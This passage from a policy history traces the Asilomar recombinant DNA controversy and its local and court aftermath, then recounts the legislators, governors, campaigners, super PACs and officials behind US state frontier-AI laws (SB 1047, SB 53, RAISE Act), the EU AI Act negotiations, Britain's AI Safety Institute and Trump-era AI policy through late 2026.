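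Eight other cities and two states eventually followed Cambridge in passing laws. Cambridge's committee still exists. Under the Cambridge Public Health Department's *Recombinant DNA Ordinance* (2022), changes to the definition of recombinant DNA count as approved if the health commissioner does not act within sixty days. Frances Kelsey worked under the same default rule and deadline at the FDA.

### Jeremy Rifkin and the frost bacteria

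The early guidelines dealt mainly with keeping altered organisms inside laboratories. By 1983 researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, wanted to release some on purpose. Certain bacteria that live on plants help ice form, and the researchers hoped an altered strain would protect crops from frost. NIH changed its rules so it could approve releases, and then approved this one.

Jeremy Rifkin, a critic of biotechnology, ran the small Foundation on Economic Trends. That September, he and several other environmentalists sued under the National Environmental Policy Act. NIH had eventually produced an environmental study of laboratory research, but had not adequately studied the environmental effects of this release. On 16 May 1984 a federal court in Washington ruled for Rifkin. The Environmental Law Reporter's *Foundation on Economic Trends v. Heckler* (1984) records the finding that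 NIH had been approving releases case by case without the necessary review. The court blocked the Berkeley test and barred NIH from approving others.

The appeals court narrowed that order on 27 February 1985. It agreed that NIH had not properly considered whether the test needed a full environmental study (Environmental Law Reporter, *Foundation on Economic Trends v. Heckler*, 1985). It kept the test on hold until the agency completed an assessment, but allowed NIH to resume approving other releases. The litigation delayed the Berkeley test by at least the nine months between the two rulings, plus however long the assessment took.

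Without Rifkin's suit, the researchers would probably have gone ahead with this test soon after NIH approved it. Another group might have sued if he had not, since Friends of the Earth had used the same law against NIH six years earlier and other groups joined his case. But they might not have sued in time.

Rifkin's later suits achieved less, because judges were as reluctant to overrule an agency on safety as they had been in Ralph Nader's case against the NRC. In June 1985 a judge refused to stop NIH from approving releases by private firms and noted, according to the trade publication Pink Sheet, that NIH could review companies' proposals but did not have to. The Environmental Protection Agency had more authority, because pesticide law covered such bacteria. In March 1986 a court upheld one of the agency's test permits, which Rifkin's foundation had challenged. The Environmental Law Reporter's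 *Foundation on Economic Trends v. Thomas* (1986) notes that the judge even accepted the agency's decision to waive some of the usual data requirements.

### Whether Asilomar was a success

Admirers see Asilomar as proof that scientists can regulate themselves. Researchers noticed a possible danger before anyone was hurt, stopped work, agreed on precautions and relaxed them when the danger proved small. The National Library of Medicine notes that three decades of research produced no new epidemic pathogen by accident. This record is reassuring about the technique, but it shows little about how much the precautions helped, since there would probably have been no epidemic without them either. James Watson, who had signed the 1974 letter, later called the moratorium "a silly emotional response", according to Distillations magazine. That seems too harsh, because the signatories could not have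 known then what later experiments would show.

The term "self-regulation" also leaves out government enforcement. The scientists' own agreement lasted about two years and, by Fredrickson's account, was weakening towards the end. After that, researchers followed the rules partly because a government agency could cut off their funding, and in Cambridge because the city could fine them. The Cambridge ordinance became law, although the National Library of Medicine's account of Berg's career says that none of the federal, state and local controls proposed in the 1970s did.

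The criticism that Asilomar headed off legislation doesn't fit the timing well. Most of the bills came in 1977, two years after the meeting, which had itself helped alert the public. Bob Neer, a Cambridge resident who later worked on the city's rules for companies, told Cambridge Day that people took the scientists' pause as a sign that something must be wrong. The guidelines probably did more than the conference to make a statute look unnecessary. Scientists also lobbied hard against the bills, and members of Congress could not agree on penalties or on federal preemption of state and local law. Fredrickson's staff had drafted the first and mildest bill, mainly to override local rules, but more ambitious proposals soon replaced it. Berg told a senator in 1977 that the whole exercise had become "nightmarish and disastrous".

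Without a statute, NIH could not compel companies to follow its guidelines. Voluntary commitments by AI companies have the same weakness. A 1980 bill would have required private laboratories at least to tell the government what they were doing, but Congress did not act on it.

The complaint that Asilomar narrowed the debate is stronger. The organisers treated recombinant DNA as a problem of laboratory safety, which biologists could solve with air locks and weakened bacteria. This made agreement possible in four days, but it left other questions to bodies that were poorly placed to answer them. In June 1982, for example, the NIH committee considered prohibiting the use of recombinant DNA to make biological weapons, but decided against it because a 1972 international convention already banned such weapons. That was a reasonable reading of the treaty, though a ban in the guidelines would have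 backed the treaty with the NIH's power over grants.

In February 2025 scientists and historians returned to Asilomar for the fiftieth anniversary. Connecticut Public (2025) quoted the view that the original conference had become "legendary" and a "mythical sort of event". Some of that year's reassessment focused instead on what happened afterwards in places like Cambridge. MIT's *Beneath the biotech boom* (2025) describes work by the historian Robin Scheffler, who found that the public arguments over safety, and the resulting rules, helped the biotechnology industry thrive around Boston.

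Some local evidence supports this. The genetic engineering company Biogen opened its first American site in Cambridge in 1983, and about 130 biotechnology companies now hold permits there. Sam Lipson, who chairs the city's biosafety committee, told Cambridge Day that the established oversight system was part of what attracted Biogen. Harvard and MIT would have drawn companies to the city anyway, so the ordinance was at most part of the reason they came. But it clearly did not drive the industry away, as many scientists had feared local regulation would.

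## Legislators and campaigners behind American state AI laws

In 1977, while Congress was failing to agree on a gene-splicing law, the city of Cambridge passed its own. States have similarly passed their own laws on frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose models), because Congress had still passed none by December 2026. Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator in California, and Alex Bores, a Democratic assemblyman in New York, usually get the credit for the state laws. Governors in both states weakened the legislators' proposals, and both men ran for the US House of Representatives in 2026.

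### Scott Wiener and SB 1047

Wiener introduced Senate Bill 1047 on 7 February 2024. Three advocacy groups sponsored it, which in California means they proposed the idea and helped the legislator pass it. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund campaigns on catastrophic risks from AI, Encode Justice is a youth organisation, and Economic Security California Action works mainly on economic inequality. These groups gave Wiener a team of the kind Mintrom describes.

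California's SB 1047 applied to AI models that cost more than $100 million to train. It aimed to prevent "critical harms", such as the use of a model to build weapons of mass destruction or carry out major cyberattacks. Before starting to train such a model, a developer had to be able to shut it down completely and have a written safety and security protocol, according to the bill's digest, reproduced by ChatGPT Is Eating the World (2024). AGORA's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* also lists annual audits and a duty to report incidents within 72 hours. The state attorney general could sue a developer whose model caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024).

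Wiener gave up some of this on 15 August, when he amended the bill substantially after advice from industry, according to Bustamante's note for the European Audiovisual Observatory. He removed a proposed state agency, the Frontier Model Division, and the threat of perjury charges, but kept a smaller Board of Frontier Models. The state Senate had passed the original bill by 32 votes to 1 in May. The Assembly approved the milder version by 48 to 16, and the Senate then passed it by 30 to 9. Opposition had grown even as the bill got weaker, probably because more companies had noticed it.

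OpenAI opposed the bill, as did Nancy Pelosi, the former Speaker of the US House, who represented San Francisco. The state's main business lobby, the California Chamber of Commerce, argued that the bill would have "stifled AI innovation" (CalChamber (2024)). But Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, had asked for many of the August changes and then said the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs.

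### Newsom's veto

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September 2024, a day before it would have become law without his signature. In his message to the state Senate, Newsom (2024) objected mainly to the bill's use of model size to decide who had to comply. He wrote that smaller, specialised models might prove just as dangerous, while the bill applied strict standards to "even the most basic functions" of a large one.

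The objection has some force, because a $100 million threshold would exempt a developer that spent $99 million on a model for designing viruses while covering one that spent $101 million on a model for summarising documents. But nobody knows in advance everything a general-purpose model can do, and a regulator can at least check what it cost to train. Newsom agreed with Wiener that California could not wait for a catastrophe before acting, and accepted that the state might have to act alone if Congress did not.

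By Greenstein's first test, the veto decided the bill's fate. An override needs two-thirds of each house, which is 54 votes in the Assembly, where the bill had received 48. The legislature had not overridden a governor in more than forty years. It is harder to say whether another governor would have signed the bill. Newsom and the majority that passed it were all Democrats, so party loyalty was not the obstacle. But any governor of California would have had to consider the state's AI industry, which Newsom said included 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies.

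### The expert report and SB 53

When Newsom vetoed SB 1047, he announced that he would ask a group of experts to help the state write workable rules. One of them, the Stanford computer scientist Fei-Fei Li, had publicly opposed the bill. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, which the group published in June 2025, recommended that developers disclose more about their safety practices, that outsiders be able to check their claims, that employees who report dangers have legal protection, and that companies report serious incidents to the government. The report took no position on any particular bill.

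Wiener had already introduced SB 53 in January 2025. At first it covered only whistleblower protection and a public computing cluster called CalCompute, both carried over from SB 1047. In July he added requirements for disclosure and incident reporting that closely followed the report's recommendations. Newsom signed the bill on 29 September 2025, exactly a year after the veto.

SB 53 requires large developers to publish and follow a framework for assessing and reducing catastrophic risks. Wiener dropped the shutdown requirement, the annual audits, the duties on companies that rent out computing power, and the attorney general's power to sue over the harm a model causes. The law penalizes a company that fails to publish its framework, violates it or misreports, but a company that follows an inadequate framework has not necessarily broken the law.

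SB 53 required much less of AI companies than SB 1047, which probably explains Newsom's change of mind better than his stated objection to the earlier bill does. Anthropic endorsed SB 53 before it passed. Newsom had complained that SB 1047 would miss small companies with dangerous specialised models, but SB 53 exempts them too. It covers models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, and its main duties apply only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million.

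Wiener contributed by returning with a second bill within months and fitting it to a report the governor had commissioned. Someone would probably have introduced a transparency bill in 2025 anyway, since Newsom had promised to work with the legislature and his experts had described what it might contain. But SB 53 might have taken longer without a legislator who already knew the subject and sponsors willing to accept less.

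### Alex Bores and the RAISE Act

Alex Bores has a graduate degree in computer science and once worked for the data analysis company Palantir. He was the lead sponsor of New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in the Assembly, and Andrew Gounardes sponsored it in the state Senate. The legislature passed it in June 2025, before California enacted SB 53.

Unlike SB 53, the RAISE Act prohibited developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, defined as at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. Developers also had to publish a safety protocol and report incidents within 72 hours. The maximum fine was $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones.

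New York governors often sign a bill only after the legislature's leaders agree to amend it the following year. Kathy Hochul used this practice to bring the RAISE Act closer to California's SB 53. She signed it in December 2025, and the agreed amendments removed the ban on releasing unreasonably risky models, limited the main duties to companies with revenue above $500 million, and cut the fines by 90%. They kept the 72-hour deadline for reporting safety incidents and added an oversight office in the state's Department of Financial Services. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027.

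| | SB 1047 (vetoed) | SB 53 | RAISE Act as amended |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Main size test** | Training cost above $100 million | Revenue above $500 million | Revenue above $500 million |
| **Published safety plan** | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| **Ability to shut down the model** | Required | Not required | Not required |
| **Annual outside audit** | Required | Not required | Not required |
| **Deadline for reporting incidents** | 72 hours | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours |
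| **Maximum fine** | 10 percent of the cost of the computing power used in training, 30 percent for repeat violations | $1 million | $1 million, $3 million for repeat violations |

SB 1047 would have allowed a first fine of up to $10 million for a model trained with $100 million of computing power, ten times the maximum in either law.

Hochul and Newsom, both Democratic governors of states with large technology or financial industries, faced similar bills, which makes them a useful comparison for Greenstein's second test. Newsom vetoed one and Hochul negotiated amendments to the other, but their states ended up with nearly the same law. This suggests that either governor was more replaceable than the dramatic 2024 veto makes it seem. It also suggests that Wiener's second bill influenced New York's law more than much of what Bores had written, though without Bores, New York might have had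 no law in 2025 for Hochul to amend.

By 2026 some bills had industry backing from the start. Illinois followed with SB 315 in July 2026, with support from AI companies. In California, parts of the industry also supported two proposals on outside checks, which SB 53 had left out. SB 813, as introduced in 2025, would let state-approved private bodies certify developers' safety practices and give certified developers some protection in lawsuits. AB 1405 would create a state register of AI auditors and set rules for their conduct.

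An AI company may support such bills because it thinks they are wise, already does what they require, or would rather have a rule it helped write than an unknown one. When industry supports a bill, its sponsor's persistence matters less. That support is also a reason to look closely at what the company gets in return, such as the legal protection in SB 813.

### Sponsors and parties in Idaho, Colorado and Illinois

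California, New York and Illinois all had Democratic governors and legislatures when they acted on frontier AI, so party control might explain these laws better than any sponsor does. Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff, in *How New Issues Become Polarized*, looked at the same question in four narrower AI laws from 2019 to 2022. They read the votes, testimony and debates for each. (Daniel and Kaylyn Schiff also ran an email experiment with legislators, which a later section covers.)

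In Idaho, the Republican representative Greg Chaney sponsored a 2019 bill on software that estimates whether a defendant is safe to release before trial. The first version required proof that the software was free of bias. Some legislators denied that it could be racially biased at all, and a representative of defence lawyers called the bill "a solution in search of a problem". Chaney then emphasised that nobody could see how the software weighed each factor, and agreed to drop the bias requirement. The bill had barely got out of committee, but it then passed the Republican-dominated legislature unanimously.

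Chaney had help from the American Bail Coalition, a trade group for companies that insure bail payments. Its director, Jeff Clayton, was central to drafting the bill. The software threatened the coalition's members because it could lead judges to release more defendants without bail. Chaney's campaign for transparency is therefore a fairly good example of Yandle's "Baptists and bootleggers", though the American Civil Liberties Union also helped by describing an earlier dispute over Idaho's use of algorithms in Medicaid, the health programme for people on low incomes.

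In 2019 Illinois passed a law requiring employers to tell applicants and get their consent before using AI to analyse video interviews. A House committee approved it without hearing any witnesses, and it won support from both parties. A 2021 amendment required employers to report applicants' race and ethnicity if they relied only on AI to choose whom to interview. Although the amendment contained no means of enforcement, a small group of Republicans voted against it.

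Colorado's Democratic majority passed a law on discrimination in insurance pricing in 2021 without Republican support. Ten insurance associations and two chambers of commerce were among those who opposed the bill or asked for radical changes, while twelve civil rights, consumer and economic justice groups supported it. A year later the state restricted the use of facial recognition in schools and by the police, and several Republicans voted in favour. Six academics supported that bill, and only two witnesses, from a security trade group and the facial recognition company Clearview AI, opposed it.

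Jacobson and colleagues attribute much of the difference to "subsystem shopping", in which a sponsor chooses whether to present AI as a new technical problem or as part of an old dispute, such as that over racial discrimination, where each party already has a position. The Colorado facial recognition bill combined policing with education, which made it look less like another argument about crime.

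These cases suggest that sponsors influenced the margin and the content of a law more than whether it passed. Colorado's Democrats could pass the insurance bill without any Republicans, and Idaho's Republicans did not need Democrats. Chaney's concession probably saved his bill, which had only narrowly left committee, but the votes it won came from fellow Republicans. The study covers only four cases and no failed bills, so it cannot show how often a skilful sponsor loses. The accompanying survey of state legislators had a response rate of about 2 percent and no replies from California.

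Doug Fiefia, a Republican state representative in Utah who used to work at Google, proposed a bill that would require AI developers to publish safety plans and report incidents within 15 days, and would protect whistleblowers. The bill was similar to SB 53, and a House committee approved it without dissent. In February 2026 the White House wrote to the Republican leader of the Utah Senate that it was "categorically opposed" to the bill and considered it "unfixable". The bill then died in the state Senate, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026).

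Opposition from national Republican leaders seems to have outweighed Fiefia's advantages, which were a legislature controlled by his own party, a background in technology and a bill modelled on one that had already passed elsewhere. But Republican voters did not punish him for the disagreement. He defeated a sitting state senator in a primary that June by 69.5 percent to 30.5, and he plans to bring the bill back in 2027.

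### Leading the Future and the race against Bores

In August 2025 technology investors and executives launched Leading the Future, a super PAC, which may spend unlimited sums on elections but may not coordinate with candidates. Its funders include the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and it advocates light federal rules in place of state laws. It copied its method from Fairshake, the cryptocurrency industry's super PAC, which spent more than $40 million in 2024 to defeat Senator Sherrod Brown of Ohio and warn other politicians. Ralph Nader had similarly made legislators fear being labeled "anti-consumer", though he relied on newspapers and had far less money.

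Bores was the only candidate Leading the Future opposed. The group spent about $8 million against him in the Democratic primary for New York's 12th congressional district, in Manhattan. Transformer's *What Alex Bores’ defeat tells us about AI politics* reports that its advertisements attacked his donors and his work for Palantir. Bores lost to another assemblyman, Micah Lasher, on 23 June 2026, by about 35 percent to 39.

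Groups opposing the industry outspent it, which makes it harder to conclude that the industry had removed a troublesome regulator. NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*, a Bloomberg report, says that Public First, a rival network that wants stricter rules, spent $15 million for Bores. Sledge (2026), in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, used federal records to put the two networks' combined total at $21.3 million, somewhat less than the sum of Bloomberg's figures. That total was 42 percent of everything the two networks spent on primaries that year. Estimates of about $27 million include other committees.

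Lasher also had advantages unrelated to AI. He had worked for the retiring congressman, Jerry Nadler, and for Hochul, and both endorsed him. Michael Bloomberg, the former mayor of New York, gave at least $10 million to support him, more than Leading the Future spent against Bores. Lasher might well have won without the AI industry's help, and some observers thought the attacks made Bores better known. In his victory speech, Lasher promised not to take his "cues" from either AI company that had taken an interest in the race.

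Leading the Future also lost support because of the victory. According to NDTV Profit, Brockman cancelled a planned second gift of $25 million after OpenAI employees protested, and Ron Conway, the committee's only named Democratic donor, said he would not give again. By late October, only 5 percent of the AI committees' direct spending had gone to contested general-election races. Sledge takes this as a sign that the committees had realised how unpopular AI had become.

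### Wiener's election and the wider results

Wiener did better than Bores. He ran for Pelosi's seat in San Francisco against Connie Chan, a city supervisor whom Pelosi had endorsed. Chan conceded on 4 November 2026, when Wiener led 55 percent to 44 with just over half the vote counted. UA.News' *Two AI-linked committees spent $4.8 million backing Graham, who lost* cited a TechCrunch report that Public First had sent $3 million to a committee supporting Wiener.

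Wiener's victory is weak evidence that voters reward AI regulation. He was already well known for his work on housing and gay and transgender rights. The Los Angeles Times' *State Sen. Scott Wiener to succeed Pelosi in San Francisco House seat* (2026) centred its account of his career on that work. His opponent was another Democrat who did not run as a defender of the AI industry. The difference between his result and Bores's probably had more to do with their opponents and local reputations than with their AI bills.

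Nationally, Public First spent more than $63 million, and 10 of its 17 congressional candidates won. Leading the Future spent at least $54 million, and 41 of its 48 candidates won, with two races still undecided when Bloomberg counted. Leading the Future had the higher win rate, but many of its candidates held safe seats and would have won without help. Spending may also fail to secure a candidate's agreement. Leading the Future spent over $2 million on advertisements for Byron Donalds, who was elected governor of Florida and came out in favour of state AI rules that the group's funders opposed.

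Public First's funding also complicates the story of citizens against an industry. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave it $1 million, and the company gave millions more to an associated non-profit on condition that the money not go to elections. Anthropic may gain if its competitors have to adopt practices it already follows, but Melnick's caution about bootleggers applies here too, because a possible gain does not show why the company gave the money. Two-thirds of voters in an NBC exit poll said AI would do society more harm than good, so politicians who want stricter rules also have an electoral reason to support them.

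### Marsha Blackburn and the 99 to 1 vote

Congress can preempt all of these laws, meaning it can override them with federal law. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most AI rules for ten years. The Senate version used federal broadband money to pressure states to comply.

Marsha Blackburn, a Republican senator from Tennessee, objected to the proposed federal ban on state AI laws because her state had passed a law in 2024 to protect musicians from AI imitations of their voices. On 29 June 2025 she agreed to a compromise with Ted Cruz of Texas, the ban's main defender in the Senate. It would have reduced the ban to five years and exempted some laws on child safety and artists' rights. The next day she withdrew her support, saying the exemptions were not good enough, and joined the Democrat Maria Cantwell in backing an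 amendment to remove the ban. The Senate adopted the amendment on 1 July by 99 votes to 1, with Cruz voting in favour.

The final margin makes the Senate look more united than it was, because senators had little reason to defend a measure that was about to lose. Earlier, the 47 Democrats and their allies had needed four Republicans to reach a majority, and Blackburn was one of only a few who had openly resisted the ten-year ban. But Josh Hawley of Missouri had also resisted it, and many Republican governors and attorneys general had objected, so the ban might have failed without her.

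Blackburn's change of mind mattered more for the five-year version. If she had kept to the deal, Cruz could have presented it as addressing Republican concerns about children and musicians, and it might have passed. Nashville's music industry gave any senator from Tennessee a reason to object, but the state's other senator, Bill Hagerty, did not lead the opposition. By Greenstein's tests, her withdrawal seems to be among the more consequential acts in this history, although the dispute returned within months.

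### From the executive order to a federal floor

On 11 December 2025 President Trump, encouraged by the appointees covered in the next section, signed Executive Order 14365. It created a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws in court and made states with "onerous" laws ineligible for certain broadband funds. Alan Butler of the Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, replied that a president cannot "eliminate" state laws. He is right that an order cannot repeal a statute, but this one can make it expensive for states to keep their AI laws.

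In 2024 Colorado passed a broad law on AI in decisions such as hiring and lending. Elon Musk's company xAI and the Justice Department sued over it. In May 2026, before any court had ruled, Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement that relies mostly on notifying people, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). The lawsuits may have hastened the change, but Polis had wanted amendments ever since he signed the original law.

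A law passed by Congress would be a more serious threat to state rules. In June 2026 Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a draft that would have preempted state AI laws for three years (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). Fiefia and 202 other state lawmakers from 42 states signed a letter against the preemption. In July the two members introduced the FRONTIER Act, which covered only developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations. It would still have barred states from imposing new duties on developers in risk disclosure, outside audits and incident reporting, the main subjects of SB 53 and the RAISE Act.

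On 19 November, after the Democrats had won both houses of Congress, Trahan published an outline that would let stricter state laws survive. If Congress required developers to report a serious incident within ten days, for example, New York could keep its 72-hour deadline, but California's ordinary 15-day deadline would give way to the federal one. A federal law that overrode stricter state rules would prevent New York from enforcing its deadline. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) describes the outline as a setback for the technology companies, which wanted a single national standard.

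The argument for federal preemption is reasonable up to a point. The Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group, counted 1,134 AI bills introduced in the states in 2025 and 131 enacted. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) reports that the group's president, Matt Schruers, told a Washington conference in December 2026 that conflicting requirements were especially hard on smaller businesses. His argument applies better to the hundreds of bills on other uses of AI than to SB 53 and the RAISE Act. The main duties in those two laws exempt companies with revenue below $500 million, and Hochul had already made the laws similar.

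The full text of the revised FRONTIER Act had not appeared by the end of November, and Obernolte had not agreed to the changes. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a Politico report that Trahan may go ahead without him. Democrats will hold 56 seats in the new Senate, four short of the 60 usually needed to end debate, and Trump could veto any bill that passes. The RAISE Act is due to take effect two days before the new Congress meets. In that Congress, Wiener will be able to vote on whether federal law should override SB 53.

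## Ministers, appointees and company insiders in AI policy

State legislators such as Wiener and Bores needed majorities and a governor's signature to pass laws. Much of national and European AI policy between 2023 and 2026 depended instead on people who could refuse a deal or spend public money, people who had a president's attention, and one person who ran a company that builds AI models.

### Tudorache and Benifei against three governments

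The European Commission, the EU's executive, proposed the AI Act in April 2021. The draft regulated AI systems according to their use. It banned a few uses, such as social scoring by governments, and set strict requirements for others, such as screening job applicants. A general-purpose model has no single use, so the draft put almost no duties on the companies that build one. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, while the European Parliament and the Council, where member governments vote, were still working on the text.

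Dragoș Tudorache, a Romanian liberal, and Brando Benifei, an Italian social democrat, led the European Parliament's work on the AI Act. In June 2023 the Parliament voted by 499 to 28 for a version that would require developers of foundation models to assess and reduce foreseeable risks, document their work and register each model in an EU database. Tudorache and Benifei then had to agree a final text with the Council in private talks.

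By October the negotiators were close to a compromise, with light duties for all general-purpose models and heavier ones for the most powerful. On 10 November the talks broke down because France, Germany and Italy objected to binding rules on the models themselves. The three governments then proposed "mandatory self-regulation through codes of conduct" in a joint paper. Developers would publish a description of each model's abilities and limits, and would face no penalties at first. The governments argued that the law should regulate what people do with AI, and that strict rules on the technology would hurt European companies trying to catch up with American ones.

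Under the Council's voting rules, four countries with more than 35 percent of the EU's population can block a law. France, Germany and Italy had about 47 percent between them, so they needed only one more country. The Parliament could also block the Act, and Tudorache and Benifei insisted on binding duties for the most powerful models. Both sides were short of time because of the European election in June 2024.

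The last round of negotiations began on 6 December and took about 36 hours over three days. Under the deal, developers of general-purpose models must keep technical documentation, have a policy for complying with EU copyright law and publish a summary of their training data. Developers whose models pose a "systemic risk" must also test them, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. The law presumes that any model trained with more than 10^25 computing operations poses such a risk. California later chose a threshold ten times as high.

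The three governments won some concessions. Open-source developers are exempt from some duties, and companies can use a code of practice to show that they comply. But the duties are binding, and a developer that breaks them can be fined up to 3 percent of its worldwide revenue.

The Parliament's negotiators, Tudorache and Benifei, did more to save the duties on general-purpose models than to create them. If they had accepted the joint paper, the Act would have contained almost nothing enforceable about those models. Other negotiators might have refused it too, since the Parliament had voted for the duties by a wide margin and the Commission wanted binding rules. Still, Tudorache and Benifei had some discretion over what to defend, and in the same talks they gave up the Parliament's complete ban on live facial recognition in public places.

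### Cédric O and Mistral

Critics of the French position often blamed Cédric O, France's digital minister until May 2022. He had become an adviser to and shareholder in Mistral, a Paris company that three researchers founded in 2023 to build general-purpose models. That June he signed an open letter in which more than 150 executives warned that the Parliament's draft would damage Europe's competitiveness. From September he sat on a committee advising the French government on generative AI. Critics saw him as a former minister using his contacts to protect a company he partly owned. O and Mistral's founders argued that Europe needed its own AI companies and that rules should apply to products rather than the models they are built on.

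The timing gives the critics some support. In the spring of 2022, when O was a minister and France chaired the Council, France proposed duties for general-purpose AI. France opposed binding rules a year and a half later, after a French company had started building such models.

But O was not the only person making Mistral's case. Its chief executive, Arthur Mensch, sat on the same government committee. Germany took the same position and had its own developer, Aleph Alpha, to consider. President Emmanuel Macron had promoted a French AI industry since at least 2018, and he criticised the Act again days after the deal. O probably strengthened a position that his former government had its own reasons to hold, but the conversations that might confirm or disprove this were private. Mistral's argument about European independence looked weaker after it announced a partnership with Microsoft in February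 2024.

### Rishi Sunak, Ian Hogarth and the British institute

In March 2023 the British government said existing regulators would oversee AI, without a new law. The next month Rishi Sunak, the prime minister, committed £100 million to a taskforce on general-purpose models, and in June he made Ian Hogarth its chair. Hogarth was a technology investor who had backed more than 50 AI start-ups and held shares in Anthropic. He had recently published an essay in the *Financial Times* warning against a race to build "God-like AI".

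Hogarth reported directly to Sunak and the technology secretary and used the taskforce's money to recruit researchers who could test models themselves. In November 2023 Sunak hosted a summit at Bletchley Park, where 28 countries and the EU signed a declaration on AI risks. He turned the taskforce into the AI Safety Institute, and several leading developers agreed to let governments test new models before release.

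That agreement had no legal force. Politico reported in April 2024 that, among the main companies, only Google DeepMind had given the institute any access to a model before release. But late that year, the institute and its American counterpart tested new models from Anthropic and OpenAI before release.

Sunak's choice of advisers also drew criticism. Matt Clifford, who helped organise the summit, was another technology investor. Politico reported that several people around the taskforce had links to effective altruism, a movement in which many members give high priority to preventing human extinction. More than 100 organisations and individuals, including trade unions and rights groups, signed a letter complaining that the summit favoured large companies and neglected people whom AI was already harming.

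Hogarth agreed to sell his holdings in companies that built general-purpose models. This dealt with the most direct conflict of interest, but it did not answer the complaint that he and his colleagues shared the industry's view of which risks matter. That complaint would have been hard to avoid entirely, because most people who can test frontier models have worked for, invested in or collaborated with the companies that make them.

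The institute has outlasted Sunak, who lost the July 2024 election. In February 2025 the Labour government renamed it the AI Security Institute and told it to concentrate on threats such as cyberattacks and weapons, and to leave out bias. It tests models before and after release, publishes testing software that others can use, and funds research on keeping AI systems under control. It still has no power to stop a release or to make a company hand over a model. Labour had promised binding rules for developers of the most powerful models, but had not passed any by autumn 2026.

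Another prime minister would probably have responded to ChatGPT in some way, and the United States announced its own institute the same week as the summit. But Sunak did not have to spend £100 million on technical staff. He and Hogarth gave the British government a way to find out what the models can do, but no new power over the companies.

### David Sacks and policy without published rules

Donald Trump promised in his 2024 campaign to repeal President Biden's order on AI safety, and did so on his first day back in office. He made David Sacks, a venture capitalist, his adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, a post the press called "AI czar". Sacks helped write the administration's AI plan of July 2025 and pressed for the December order against state AI laws. Trump had chosen the general direction before Sacks arrived, but the December order owed more to Sacks, because he kept pursuing the idea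 after the Senate had rejected it.

The New York Times reported in November 2025 that Sacks had kept hundreds of investments in companies connected to AI. He denied any conflict of interest, and his spokeswoman said government service had cost him money. He later stepped down, but The Korea Times' *Trump confirms national intelligence chief as new AI czar* (2026) reports that he still advises Trump, as does Jensen Huang, head of the chipmaker Nvidia.

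By June 2026 the administration was intervening in the industry despite its opposition to regulation. Axios' *Trump's shadow AI policy* describes a mixture of export controls, voluntary testing and conditions on government purchases, often aimed at particular companies and with few published standards. Anthropic was negotiating with the government over lifting export controls on its latest models. Its competitors were working out how to comply with a new executive order on government review of advanced models, although the review was voluntary.

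A company negotiating with the White House has none of the protections of formal rulemaking, such as public comment and court review. Officials have more discretion in such talks than Frances Kelsey had at the FDA, where she had to list a drug application's deficiencies in writing. Outsiders also have more difficulty finding out who made a decision, so Greenstein's tests may be impossible to apply to many of these decisions.

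### The September accord and Jay Clayton

On 29 September 2026, AI executives met Trump at the White House and signed the Accord on Super Intelligence, which uses Trump's preferred name for AI. The companies promised internal controls and review by an independent auditor or evaluator. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it is voluntary, and companies that ignore it face no legal penalty.

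On 4 October Trump named Jay Clayton to lead a new Super Intelligence Force, which coordinates federal AI policy. Clayton is a corporate lawyer who chaired the Securities and Exchange Commission in Trump's first term and became director of national intelligence in August 2026. Other members include the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission and the Pentagon's chief technology officer, according to Republic World's *After White House Meet With AI CEOs, Trump Taps Jay Clayton*. The force answers to Trump and his chief of staff. Financial Express' *Who is Jay Clayton?* says it has 120 days to report on AI's risks and opportunities and the government's role, which would make the report due in about early February 2027.

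Clayton had sided with Trump before his appointment. Asianet Newsable's *Trump Names Jay Clayton AI Czar, Head Of 'Super Intelligence Force'* reports that in a television interview on 30 September, he rejected a pause in developing more advanced models and said that existing consumer-protection and product-liability laws could deal with harms from AI. Little evidence so far suggests that another Trump appointee would have acted differently.

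Clayton also said the government would promote AI and safety together, as it once had with aviation. Aviation is an awkward precedent because Congress removed the promotion of air travel from the Federal Aviation Administration's duties in 1996, after a fatal crash drew attention to the conflict between promotion and safety. Critics of the AEC had likewise objected that it both promoted and regulated nuclear power.

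The Justice Department announced a task force of its own on 5 November. National Law Review's *The Implications of DOJ’s New Super Intelligence Task Force* explains that the new task force will coordinate criminal and civil cases involving AI and act as the department's main contact with Clayton's force. It also takes over the work of the task force Trump created to challenge state AI laws. The new task force's instructions include advising on proposals that promote AI "without burdensome regulation", so it seems unlikely to push Clayton towards stricter rules.

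### Dario Amodei's call to slow down

The accord's promise of outside review followed a proposal by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) argued that companies must improve their models more slowly so that work on preventing harm can keep up, partly because AI had advanced much faster since the summer. He committed Anthropic to letting independent evaluators work inside the company with access like an employee's. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, made the same commitment for his company on 12 September.

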